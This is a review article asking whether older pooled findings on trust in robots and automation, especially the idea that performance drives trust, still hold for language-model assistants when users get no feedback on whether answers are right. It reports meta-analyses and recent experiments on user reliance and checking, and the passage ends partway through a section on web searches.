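# Do older pooled findings on trust in machines hold for language-model assistants?

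## What pooled studies found about trust before language models

Since the 1980s, researchers in psychology and human factors, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who operate it, have asked what makes a person willing to leave part of a job to an alarm, an autopilot, a decision aid or a robot, and how well that willingness matches what the machine can do. The same questions apply to language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary prose, but their errors can be harder to notice. An operator who watches a robot drive into a ditch knows that it has failed, while someone who asks an assistant about a clause in a lease often cannot tell, then or later, whether the answer was right.

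The change matters because the best-known result of the older research is that a machine's performance is among the strongest influences on how much people trust it. If users cannot see how well a machine performs, their trust may depend more on how fluent or confident its answers sound, or on whether the answers agree with them. Whether the older result applies to language-model assistants depends first on exactly what researchers found and in what kind of studies.

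### Terms and measures

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system that could let them down, though definitions vary somewhat. Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, contains the largest pooled analysis discussed here. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, a definition taken from research on trust between people. Other researchers treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers using either definition mostly measure trust by questionnaire, with items such as "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

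Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, for example adopting its answer or overruling it. People do not always rely on the systems they say they trust. Yu found a correlation of only .26 between a trusting attitude and trusting behaviour across the studies that measured both.

An antecedent is a factor that comes before trust and raises or lowers it, such as reliability or human likeness. Some antecedents reach the user as performance cues, which are evidence about whether the system was right, such as an error the user sees. Others are surface cues, which are features of an answer or its delivery that can vary independently of accuracy, such as fluency or expressed confidence. Feedback is information the user receives about whether an answer was correct.

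Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Too much trust leads people to follow bad output, and too little leads them to leave useful equipment unused. The usual example of too little trust is SWORD, a robot system that the US military deployed to Iraq in 2007 to support combat. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. They may have been right, which shows how hard it is to judge calibration from trust alone. Evidence of too much trust comes from four results that Yu pooled, in which people who trusted an AI more did worse at the task they shared with it, with a correlation of −.38. In one of those experiments, on designing nutritious meals, the more trusting participants relied more on the system's wrong predictions.

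A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The analyst first converts each result into a common effect size, a standard measure of how strong a relation is. One such measure, the correlation r, runs from −1 to +1 and shows how closely two measurements rise and fall together, with 0 for no linear relation. Another, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The groups might be people who worked with a reliable robot and people who worked with an unreliable one. By convention, an r of about .10 is small, .25 medium and .40 large, and the matching values of d are .20, .50 and .80. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a d of .71 would mean a difference of about 0.85 points. Some analysts, including Yu, report ρ, an r they have adjusted upwards to correct for imprecise questionnaires.

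The two measures usually come from different designs. In a correlational study, researchers ask people to rate a machine and check whether those who rate it highly also trust it. In an experiment, researchers vary the machine's behaviour between groups and compare how much each group trusts it. Only the experiment gives direct evidence that the machine's behaviour affects trust.

### Robots and automation

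In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) made one of the first attempts to quantify what influences trust in robots. They collected 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten of these supplied 69 usable correlations, and 11 supplied 47 usable experimental comparisons. They grouped the factors by whether they belonged to the robot, the human or the environment, then divided the robot's factors into performance (such as reliability, failure rate and false alarms) and attributes (such as human likeness, personality and physical closeness).

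In the correlational studies, the robot's performance had an average correlation of r = .34 with trust, while its attributes averaged .03. Human factors (r = .09) and environmental factors (r = .11) were weakly related to trust. Performance also had the larger effect in the experiments, but the gap was narrower (d = .71 for performance and .47 for attributes). Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot's performance was most strongly associated with trust, and this conclusion has shaped the field since.

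The experimental figures can be converted to correlations for comparison. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), which gives an r of about .33 for performance and .23 for attributes. The figure for performance is about the same in both designs, but the figure for attributes is almost zero in the correlational studies and respectable in the experiments. The experiments therefore give much weaker grounds than the correlations for thinking that a robot's appearance and manner hardly matter.

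The experimental figure for performance also rests on only two studies, as the team pointed out. Their longer Army report, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), lists every source study with its individual results and shows that only one of the two varied reliability. In 2011, therefore, the pooled experimental evidence that accuracy raises trust in robots came from one dissertation, Ross (2008), *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*. It contributed nine comparisons between higher and lower reliability, with values of d from −.08 to 1.12. In the other study, by Tsui, Desai and Yanco, "performance" mainly meant speed, and participants trusted slower robot movements more than faster ones. Slowness may well be reassuring in a machine that moves through a corridor, but it has nothing to do with whether the machine is right.

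The correlational averages also combine very different results. The Army report includes level of automation, meaning how much the machine does by itself, under performance, and this factor had the highest correlation in the set (.86). Ross's nine correlations for reliability ran from −.43 to .31. Under attributes, 15 of the 22 correlations also came from Ross, and nearly all of those concerned a robot's type or human likeness and were close to zero. The few correlations for robot personality in other studies were much further from zero, including .70, .73 and −.48. The attribute average of .03 is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a machine's manner, which is the main attribute a text-based assistant has.

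*A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the method from robots to automation in general, using 164 pairwise effects from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Factors in the machine had an average r of .41 with trust and an average g of .53 (g is a version of d with a small correction for small samples). Factors in the person had averages of r = .16 and g = .49, so this larger set of studies did not support the earlier impression that human factors hardly matter. However, the machine-related figures cover the system's characteristics as a whole, so they don't show whether its accuracy or its appearance matters more.

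*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) updated the 2011 robot analysis. It kept the three categories of human, robot and context, and found significant individual antecedents of trust within each. It also identified several influences besides performance that the earlier analysis had too few studies to detect.

### Artificial intelligence before ChatGPT

Robots and alarms differ from systems that converse. The reviews of trust in artificial intelligence cover more similar systems, but all of these predate the wide use of language models.

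Glikson and Woolley (2020), in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed twenty years of experiments without pooling the numbers. They distinguished robots, virtual agents (a chatbot or avatar with an identity but no body) and embedded AI, which works inside another product where the user may not notice it. They also separated cognitive trust, based on a judgement of competence, from emotional trust, based on feeling. Reliability, transparency, tangibility and immediacy behaviours (conduct that makes an agent seem close and responsive) mattered for cognitive trust, while human likeness mattered specifically for emotional trust. On this account, whether performance or human likeness matters more depends on which kind of trust a questionnaire measures.

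*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) was the first meta-analysis specifically about trust in AI. It pooled 65 articles and compared four uses: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms without a body. Characteristics of the person, the AI and their shared context all predicted trust. Reliability and human likeness were both significant predictors, and the team concluded that some factors that influence trust are unrelated to how well the AI performs. They recommended the results to designers who want to raise or lower trust. In *Trust in AI*, a talk about the same analysis at a US National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) pointed out that a designer could use the model to raise trust even in a malevolent system. He still called reliability critical, and he said there was very little rigorous research on trust in AI.

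The most detailed figures come from Yu, who searched the literature up to April 2023 and pooled 592 effect sizes from 104 articles. The table gives the results for performance and competing predictors of trust.

| Factor that researchers related to trust in AI | Studies | ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 8 | .70 | .61 to .79 |
| Attitude toward technology in general | 8 | .65 | .37 to .93 |
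| Social influence (important others favour using the AI) | 9 | .57 | .49 to .65 |
| Information quality | 23 | .37 | .26 to .48 |
| Anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities in the AI) | 27 | .32 | .22 to .42 |
| Perceived benevolence | 6 | .27 | .13 to .41 |
| Transparency | 66 | .26 | .21 to .31 |
| AI performance | 68 | .24 | .18 to .30 |
| Perceived integrity | 12 | .20 | .06 to .34 |

Performance is still positively related to trust, and the finding is hard to dismiss because it draws on 68 studies. But performance no longer has the highest estimate; anthropomorphism does. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the analysis is best read as supporting neither order. The relation between performance and trust also varies a great deal from study to study. Yu estimates that in most settings the true value lies between −.09 and .56, which runs from no effect, or a slightly negative one, to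 a very large one, so the average does not predict what will happen in a new setting.

Information quality is the factor closest to what an assistant produces. In Yu's coding, it covers how rich, precise and personal the information is. Precision may be a fair sign of quality in a navigation aid or a diagnostic system, but a language model can produce a precise, detailed and personal answer that is false. For its users, the same variable could therefore be a surface cue rather than a sign of accuracy.

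The correlation between performance and trust also varied with how researchers measured trust: ρ was .28 for trust as an attitude (42 studies), .23 for the intention to use or follow the AI (8 studies) and .14 for actual behaviour (13 studies). Yu's test for a difference between the three was not significant, so the fall from .28 to .14 is suggestive at best. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that whatever affects questionnaire answers affects reliance to the same degree. Behaviour also depends on workload and on people's confidence in their own judgement.

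Two of Yu's other checks support applying the results to newer systems. Performance is not listed among the factors whose link with trust differed meaningfully between robots, virtual agents and embedded algorithms, and most of the average effects did not change significantly with the year of publication. Neither check covers generative AI, and Yu leaves open whether people judge such systems by different factors. Newer reviews have begun to examine this question.

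### Perceived ability and actual performance

In the table, trust correlates much more strongly with perceived ability (ρ = .70) than with AI performance (ρ = .24), which is puzzling at first because the two sound like the same thing.

Perceived ability and actual performance are different variables. Perceived ability is a user's belief, which researchers measure by asking how far people agree with statements such as "The AI is very capable and proficient". Actual performance is a property of the system, such as the share of its recommendations that are correct, and an experimenter can set it at 60 or 90 percent without telling users. It can affect trust only if users see some evidence of it and change their beliefs about the system. A high correlation between perceived ability and trust therefore doesn't show how much actual performance affects perceived ability.

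Suppose, for a rough calculation, that accuracy affects trust only through perceived ability and that the relations are linear. The correlation between accuracy and trust is then the correlation between accuracy and perceived ability multiplied by the correlation between perceived ability and trust. In the experiments that Yu pooled, performance had a ρ of .15 with trust. If perceived ability correlates with trust at .70, accuracy correlates with perceived ability at .15 / .70, or about .21. The inputs come from different sets of studies, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that accuracy is less closely related to perceived ability than perceived ability is to trust.

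In three experimental studies of decision aids, participants judged an aid's reliability from the evidence in front of them, and their judgment could differ from its true reliability. Johnson's *Type of automation failure* confirmed an earlier observation that people often perceive an aid as less reliable than it is. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a 2006 dissertation, reports that the timing of errors affected both participants' estimates of reliability and the trust they expressed, with recent errors lowering both. Oduor's *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* found that users' perception of an aid's reliability directly influenced their trust in it.

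Yu's category of AI performance includes measured accuracy, system quality and perceived usefulness, so it mixes properties of the system with people's beliefs about it. This probably explains part of why performance correlated more strongly with trust in the 38 correlational studies (ρ = .36) than in the 29 experiments (ρ = .15). Correlational studies often rely only on people's ratings, while experimenters can vary the system itself. The difference between the two designs was again not significant in the formal test, although their confidence intervals do not overlap. A correlation of .15 corresponds to a d of about .30, less than half the .71 that Hancock and colleagues obtained from two robot experiments.

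The .70 figure may also overstate the influence of perceived ability. The same people usually rate both ability and trust, in one sitting and on similar scales, so anyone who simply likes the system will rate it highly on both. Some of the questions mean nearly the same thing, such as whether a system is capable and whether the respondent has confidence in it. Trust may also affect perceived ability, since someone who already trusts a system may infer that it must be good. The relation is still real, but .70 describes how closely the two beliefs are linked, and is a much weaker guide to what would happen to trust if engineers improved the system.

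### What participants did and what they could see

Much of the older research on automation uses a detection task. In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt asked participants to decide whether an enemy target was present in each of a series of images, as a drone operator might. A diagnostic aid gave a recommendation before each image appeared. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was and whether its errors were false alarms or misses.

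In such a task, participants can often judge the aid's accuracy even if nobody announces the correct answer, because the question has only two possible answers and the evidence is on the screen. A participant who sees a tank after the aid has reported no target has seen the aid fail. Participants gain experience of the aid as they view more images over a session. Ross studied a related situation in which people dealt with the recommendations and errors of several human or robotic observers at once. The machines in the main reliability study of the 2011 analysis therefore gave advice, which makes them somewhat more like an assistant than the word "robot" suggests.

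In other robot studies, participants met a machine in the same room or on a screen, sometimes so that researchers could compare the two. Participants could watch the robot move and see whether it succeeded at a physical job. Hancock and colleagues note that in nearly all of this work, researchers measured trust only once, by questionnaire, after a specific interaction. The AI studies are more varied and include medical diagnosis, product recommendation, automated driving and virtual assistants, but Glikson and Woolley found the same reliance on short experiments with small samples. They warn that trust is likely to develop differently over longer periods and when more is at stake.

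The pooled analyses did not sort studies by whether participants received feedback, which is the most important gap for judging whether the findings transfer to language-model assistants. Hancock and colleagues grouped their material by the kind of factor that might influence trust. Yu compared studies by the form of the AI, the measure of trust, the research design and the setting (online or offline). Neither analysis tested whether performance matters more when participants can see the correct answer. The pooled figures therefore combine studies with and without feedback, although feedback may determine whether performance can affect trust at all. Measuring the effect of removing feedback requires experiments that vary it directly.

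### Three claims that could carry over

"Performance drives trust" is shorthand for several claims, and any one of them could hold for language-model assistants while the others fail.

The most practical claim is that greater actual reliability raises trust. The evidence for it is real but modest. The 2011 figure rests on one dissertation, and Yu's much larger set of experiments gives an average of .15 for a performance category broader than accuracy. For the claim to hold in everyday use, users have to notice differences in accuracy through their own knowledge, checking, or later consequences. Otherwise, they could trust two assistants the same amount if both write equally well, even if one is wrong more often.

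The best supported relation in the older research, at least as a correlation, is that people trust a system more when they believe it is capable. There is little reason to expect this to disappear with a new technology, because it does not depend on where the belief came from. For the same reason, it does not show whether people's trust matches the system's actual ability. A user who infers ability from a long record of correct answers and a user who infers it from polished sentences would both fit the pattern.

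The ranking of performance above attributes such as human likeness has the weakest support of the three. The 2011 averages favour it, clearly in the correlations and less clearly in the experiments, but Yu's later and larger analysis does not. The ranking also compares performance only with attributes that robot researchers chose to study. The 2011 analysis covered human likeness, personality, robot type, adaptability and proximity, but not the fluency, length or expressed confidence of an answer.

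## How observed performance becomes trust when feedback is missing

A machine's error lowers a person's trust only if the person notices it, takes it as evidence about the machine's ability, and then revises their trust. If an assistant misreads a clause in a lease, for example, the tenant may miss the error or blame a badly worded question. Correct answers raise trust through the same steps, so a tenant who can't tell that an answer was right learns nothing from it about how good the assistant is.

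The pooled analyses compared the machine's accuracy with the person's trust. A weak relation between them, such as the average correlation of .15 in the experiments Yu pooled, could mean that people missed the machine's errors or that they noticed and forgave them. More feedback would do little to change trust if people forgive errors, but if they miss them, trust depends on how easy wrong answers are to spot in each task.

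### When the truth appears

Some tasks, including the detection tasks in the older research, expose errors at once. A user who runs a short program written by an assistant knows within seconds that something is wrong if it crashes. But some errors in code stay hidden, because a program can run smoothly and still calculate the wrong total.

In other tasks, users can find errors only by taking the time to check. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether the article exists and supports the claim, but users who decide not to check don't learn whether the assistant was right.

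People who receive medical advice find out only later whether it was right, and even then the evidence is often unclear. A patient who follows a wrong suggestion may recover anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give financial, dietary and career advice as further examples of delayed feedback. They add that the outcome of a job application or a business decision depends on many things, so people cannot easily trace a failure back to the assistant.

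People never learn the correct answer to some questions. They may never find out what a friend meant by a remark, and many historical and political questions are never settled.

The user's knowledge matters as much as the task. A pharmacist may see immediately that a dose is wrong, while a patient would have to look it up. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult language models about things they do not already know. The typical user is therefore more like the patient.

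### An illustrative model of noticing

A small model shows how much this matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how people behave.

Let e be the assistant's error rate, q the chance that the user notices an error, and f the chance that the user wrongly rejects a correct answer. The share of answers that the user believes to be wrong, the perceived error rate, is then

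eq + (1 − e)f

which is the same as f + e(q − f). When the true error rate rises by one percentage point, the perceived rate rises by only q − f points. If q and f are equal, the user rejects good and bad answers equally often, and their impression contains no information about the assistant's accuracy.

Now let the error rate rise from .05 to .20, so that the assistant makes four times as many mistakes.

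| Kind of task | q | f | Perceived rate when e = .05 | Perceived rate when e = .20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are easy to see | .95 | .02 | .067 | .206 |
| Errors are hard to see | .30 | .10 | .11 | .14 |

The user's impression closely follows a change in the true rate when errors are easy to see, but when they are hard to see, an increase of 15 percentage points looks like an increase of three.

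Chance makes the problem worse, because people judge from a limited number of answers. Suppose a user judges 50 answers from each of two assistants, one with an error rate of .05 and the other with .20. If errors are easy to see, the user will count about three from the better assistant and ten from the worse, and will almost never rank them in the wrong order. If errors are hard to see, the user will count, on average, about five and a half from the better assistant and seven from the worse. The worse assistant will seem to have made fewer mistakes roughly a quarter of the time.

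In this model, missing feedback can lead users to trust good assistants too little as well as bad ones too much. With q = .30 and f = .10, users perceive an assistant's error rate correctly only when it is .125. They overestimate lower rates and underestimate higher ones, so good and bad assistants seem more alike than they are.

In the model, q and f are fixed, although both probably change with the user's knowledge and effort. The model also leaves out what users believed before they saw any answers, and it covers the perceived error rate but not any resulting change in trust. Experiments can test each of these steps.

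### Trust in one answer, before and after the truth

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) measured trust in the same chatbot twice to see how trust changes when people learn the truth about its answer. The participants were 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

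Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw one with a serious error. The errors were watering the plant every day, multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and starting the drug at 500 mg twice daily when the correct starting dose was 100 mg. Most screenshots also had a factuality indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a row of source icons, meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. Participants studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the chatbot. They learned on the next screen whether the answer was correct, then rated the chatbot again.

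Before participants learned whether the answers were correct, they trusted the chatbot that had answered correctly only slightly more than the one that had not (d = .084). Afterwards, the difference was very large (d = 1.935). These values convert to correlations of about .04 and .70, using the formula for two equal groups. Yu's average of .15 lies between them. One might expect this if the older experiments mixed tasks with and without feedback, but many other differences between the studies could produce the same figure.

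In their first ratings, participants trusted the chatbot a little more when the screen showed a confidence label or source icons than when it showed a percentage. These differences disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right.

The experiment suggests that the main difficulty is noticing errors. When participants learned that an answer was wrong, they trusted the chatbot much less. Before that, they gave even the wrong answers an average accuracy rating of 3.6 out of 5. They seem to have assumed that the chatbot was probably right, which would also explain why learning that an answer was wrong affected their trust more than learning that it was right. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

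The figure of 1.935 is probably near the upper limit of what feedback can do, because the researchers told participants the truth outright and then asked for a rating, which comes close to inviting a change. Everyday feedback is rarely so clear. The .084 may be too low for situations where people have a reason to be careful, because participants looked at a single screenshot and had no decision to make.

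In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, Warren and colleagues asked how often people had received false or inaccurate answers from chatbots in the past 30 days. About 81 percent recalled at least one, and 95 percent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether answers were accurate. Users could report only the errors they noticed, so the 19 percent who recalled none may have had unusually accurate chatbots or may have missed the mistakes.

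### Reliance over repeated answers

People who see only a single screenshot can't learn from experience. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn over several conversations how accurate an assistant is, and whether they need feedback to do so. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

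The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured reliance, rather than stated trust, by recording whether the participant switched.

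The clearest test is the third experiment, which randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The final question for each participant was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation, 67 percent followed a model that had been right four times, and 21 percent followed one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 38 percent followed the model that had been right and 48 percent followed the one that had been wrong, a difference that chance could easily explain.

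Feedback did not protect every participant from the model's errors. Those who knew that the model had been right four times were the most likely to accept its wrong answer to the fifth question. Their reliance matched the model's track record better, but they could not tell from that record whether the next answer would be right.

At the end of the first two experiments, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. With feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the helpful model, which was always right, 4.6 for the mixed one, and 5.6 for the unhelpful one, which was always wrong. Without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful models was therefore 2.6 points with feedback and 1.0 without it. The scale does not measure an error rate directly, but the model of noticing predicts this smaller difference without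 feedback.

Without feedback, participants in the second experiment had some sense that the helpful model made fewer mistakes, but they did not act on it. They adopted the model's final answer 90 percent of the time after a helpful record, 88 percent after a mixed one and 89 percent after an unhelpful one.

### How often people reject true and false answers

People in these experiments noticed some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81 percent of the time when it was true and 48 percent of the time when it was false. Yet they went on to rely on both models alike. This is likely because participants who rejected an answer never learned whether it was wrong, so they had little reason to think less of the model.

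Jones and colleagues also combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the model's track record could not explain whether its current answer was true. Treating a refusal to switch as a sign that the participant thought the model was wrong gives a rough estimate of q and f. Participants who were 50 percent confident in their own answer rejected about 18 percent of the false answers and 17 percent of the true ones. At 90 percent confidence, they rejected about 40 percent of the false answers and 23 percent of the true ones. The estimated gap between q and f was about 1 percentage point for the unsure participants and 17 points for the confident ones.

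With the second pair of values, an increase in an assistant's error rate from .05 to .20 would raise the perceived rate only from about .24 to .26. With the first pair, the perceived rate would hardly change. These estimates are crude because people can refuse to switch out of stubbornness and because the researchers had told the model to be persuasive. They also come only from conversations in which the two sides disagreed. Still, they suggest that the invented values for hard-to-see errors were not too pessimistic.

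Explanations seem to help people notice some errors. In part of the third experiment, participants received only a one-line hint that named an answer. Without feedback, they were no more likely to reject false answers than true ones in the early rounds. A full argument gives readers reasoning they can find fault with, but it is also more convincing. Participants followed the model on the final question 42 percent of the time after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a one-line hint.

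### Where trust starts

If people learn little about an assistant from using it, their initial expectations matter more. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer model with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. The first time participants disagreed with an adviser, before it had any record, they switched to the model's answer 83 percent of the time and to a human's 50 percent of the time. Once the advisers had a record, participants followed a model with a perfect record 90 percent of the time and one with a mixed record 55 percent of the time. The record made little difference for human advisers, whom participants followed 51 percent of the time when it was perfect and 45 percent when it was mixed.

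With feedback, then, track records affect reliance on language models at least as much as the older research would suggest. But the effect was mainly to lower reliance, which began high and fell when participants learned of errors. The evidence that it rose after correct answers was weaker. Without feedback, reliance did not fall, and in the second experiment it showed no systematic change over the series in any group.

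Earlier research on human advisers gives some reason to expect better. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people could learn how good an adviser was without feedback when the advice was a numerical estimate, such as the year of a historical event. Even someone who does not know the exact year of the US constitution can tell that an adviser who answers 1450 knows little about it. A wrong choice between two answers is harder to spot, and a language model can give plausible reasons for it. Whether people can learn how good an adviser is without feedback therefore depends partly on how easily they can recognize its errors.

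The experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could make differences in accuracy either easier or harder to detect. No popular assistant is wrong every time, so real differences in accuracy are smaller and harder to detect. But people use the same assistant for months, which could reveal differences that the participants' five short conversations did not.

### When people would otherwise say "I don't know"

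Users should find it hardest to notice an AI's mistakes when they have no idea of the answer. An experiment from before the wide use of language models supports this. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) compares two versions of a prediction task, one of them anonymized so that participants had no strong intuitions. Participants agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time in the anonymized version and 54 percent in the regular one.

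Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined how AI advice affects people's willingness to decline to make a judgment when they know they have no basis for one. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

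In one of the experiments, participants without access to the model declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, and those with access declined 3 percent. Across the experiments, when accuracy earned no money, the share of correct answers was 27.5 percent without the model and 9.2 percent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, however, participants' average confidence in their answers was higher with the model (75.9 out of 100) than without it (29.6).

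Participants with access to the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. Those who would have said "I don't know" had little basis for judging the advice, yet they adopted it and felt more confident than before. A user in this position has a q close to zero and doesn't notice that anything is missing.

In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants $0.10 for each correct answer and deducted $0.10 for each wrong one. When participants could choose whether to see advice, those with money at stake asked for it less often. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and payment still raised accuracy from 7 to 14 percent, so the paid participants must have rejected more of the advice. They may have acted on doubts that they would have ignored without a reward, or they may have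 looked up the answers, which the researchers did not record. In either case, q depends partly on motivation.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured reliance and people's confidence in their own answers but not trust in the model, so people may have followed it simply because any answer seemed better than none. The questions were also deliberately unusual. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right, and so often reasonable to follow, reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

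### The three claims without feedback

Of the three claims from the older research, the claim that greater reliability raises trust holds up least well when feedback is missing. Reliability has almost no effect on trust for a single chatbot answer, and over five conversations, reliance did not detectably differ between an assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong. Reliability should still raise trust where the task itself exposes errors, as when a program crashes, and among users who know the subject well. With clear feedback, it strongly raises trust in language models, so the technology itself does not prevent the effect.

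Of the older claims, the one most likely to hold for language-model assistants is still that people trust a system more when they believe it is capable. The new experiments support it only indirectly, and they suggest that it holds less well for reliance than for trust. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants judged the conversational model more likely to be mistaken than the one-line hints, but they followed it more often.

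The older finding that performance matters more than other attributes does not hold in its original form. In the screenshot experiment, some participants saw a sign of confidence, either a few words or a number. Among them, correct answers scored about 0.16 points higher than wrong ones for perceived accuracy on the five-point scale, and answers shown with high confidence scored 0.15 points higher than those shown with low confidence. Before participants knew which answers were right, the level of confidence shown therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as correctness did. Correctness had the larger effect only after the researchers revealed it.

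One meta-analysis of robots appears to point the other way. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues) pooled 21 studies and grouped them by what made participants vulnerable. The average effect on trust was largest (g = .49) when people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was, compared with .13 to .27 when they disclosed personal information, risked money in a game or worked near a large robot. The team concluded that researchers who want to build trust should improve how robots perform when users are unsure of the robots' reliability.

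The data do not support that advice well. The four averages did not differ significantly (p = .53), and most of the studies behind the .49 varied the robot's voice, gaze or remarks, or compared a robot with a tablet, rather than varying how well the robot performed. In one, a robot that made comments expressing vulnerability during a game earned more trust than one that made neutral comments (g = .81). A comparison between algorithms with and without learning had by far the largest effect, but McKenna and colleagues removed it as an outlier. The remaining studies are better evidence that a machine's manner affects trust when people are unsure of its competence than that its competence does.

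People who lack information about a model's performance may also judge it by their own opinions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who knew nothing about a model's performance based their reliance partly on how often it agreed with them when they felt confident. The influence of agreement changed once participants learned the model's overall accuracy.

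## When users check an answer, and what checking does to trust

Users who receive no feedback can look for it by opening a source the assistant cites, searching the web, or asking another assistant the same question. If people did this often and well, they would learn how accurate an assistant is, and the older finding about performance and trust might apply to language models after all.

### Checking as a decision

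A check takes time, and it pays off only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals it. Let p be the user's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would expose the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

pdL > c

In Huang and Hong (2025), *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, participants took an average of 39 seconds to judge a ChatGPT answer from their own knowledge and 82 seconds when they also had search results, so checking added about 43 seconds. Suppose a check exposes seven errors in ten. For a user who puts the chance of an error at 5 percent, checking is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer would be at least as bad as losing about 20 minutes. For a user who puts it at 20 percent, the threshold is about five minutes.

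Few people do this arithmetic, but it shows why prior trust matters. Trust lowers p, so people who trust an assistant most have the least reason to check it and rarely see evidence that would correct them. People who trust it too little check more often, so they have more chances to find that its answers were right. Excessive trust should therefore last longer than excessive distrust.

People should also check more when more is at stake, but the main experiments on checking did not vary the stakes. The closest evidence comes from Marcoccia and colleagues, who found that participants with money at stake asked for AI advice on film questions less often.

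### Habitual checkers and habitual trusters

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people do when they are free to check a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer and source links from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and a button that opened a Google search for the question. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could send it more messages or visit any other website, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

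Participants looked at one or more other pages for a little over 60 percent of the answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, were less popular, and 59 percent of participants never opened one. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking only under certain conditions, so more people seem to have thought they checked selectively than actually did.

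Yazan and colleagues then modelled what predicted a visit to an ordinary website. The variances they report imply that about 90 percent of the variation their predictors left unexplained was between participants, and almost none was between questions. Whether the chatbot was right made no difference to the odds of a visit, but an increase of one standard deviation in trust in chatbots cut those odds by more than 90 percent. Participants were somewhat more likely to visit a website when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Participants who trusted chatbots more also consulted other AI tools less, but they sent more messages to the chatbot itself, which is a weak check because the same system may repeat its mistake.

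One reason people's existing views predicted checking better than the answers did is that the right and wrong answers looked alike. The researchers had edited them to have a similar structure and made sure all the links worked, so participants had few visible differences to act on. The result shows that people didn't sense hidden errors and then check them, but they might still respond to a visible warning.

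The role of trust is also less certain than it looks, because participants answered the trust questionnaire after the task. The questions were about AI chatbots in general, but someone who had just caught this one in several errors might well have given lower ratings. Low trust could therefore be partly a result of checking, not only a cause of it.

In either case, trust did not help participants tell good answers from bad. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Knowledge of AI terms such as "hallucination" (a false statement that a model presents as fact) predicted better accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but it did not predict more checking. Perhaps this knowledge helped participants judge what they found when they checked.

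### What a search turns up

Participants who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited more ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people started from the chatbot's answer and looked for agreement between sources, so one web page that agreed with the answer was enough to satisfy them. Another AI tool can search several sources and combine them.

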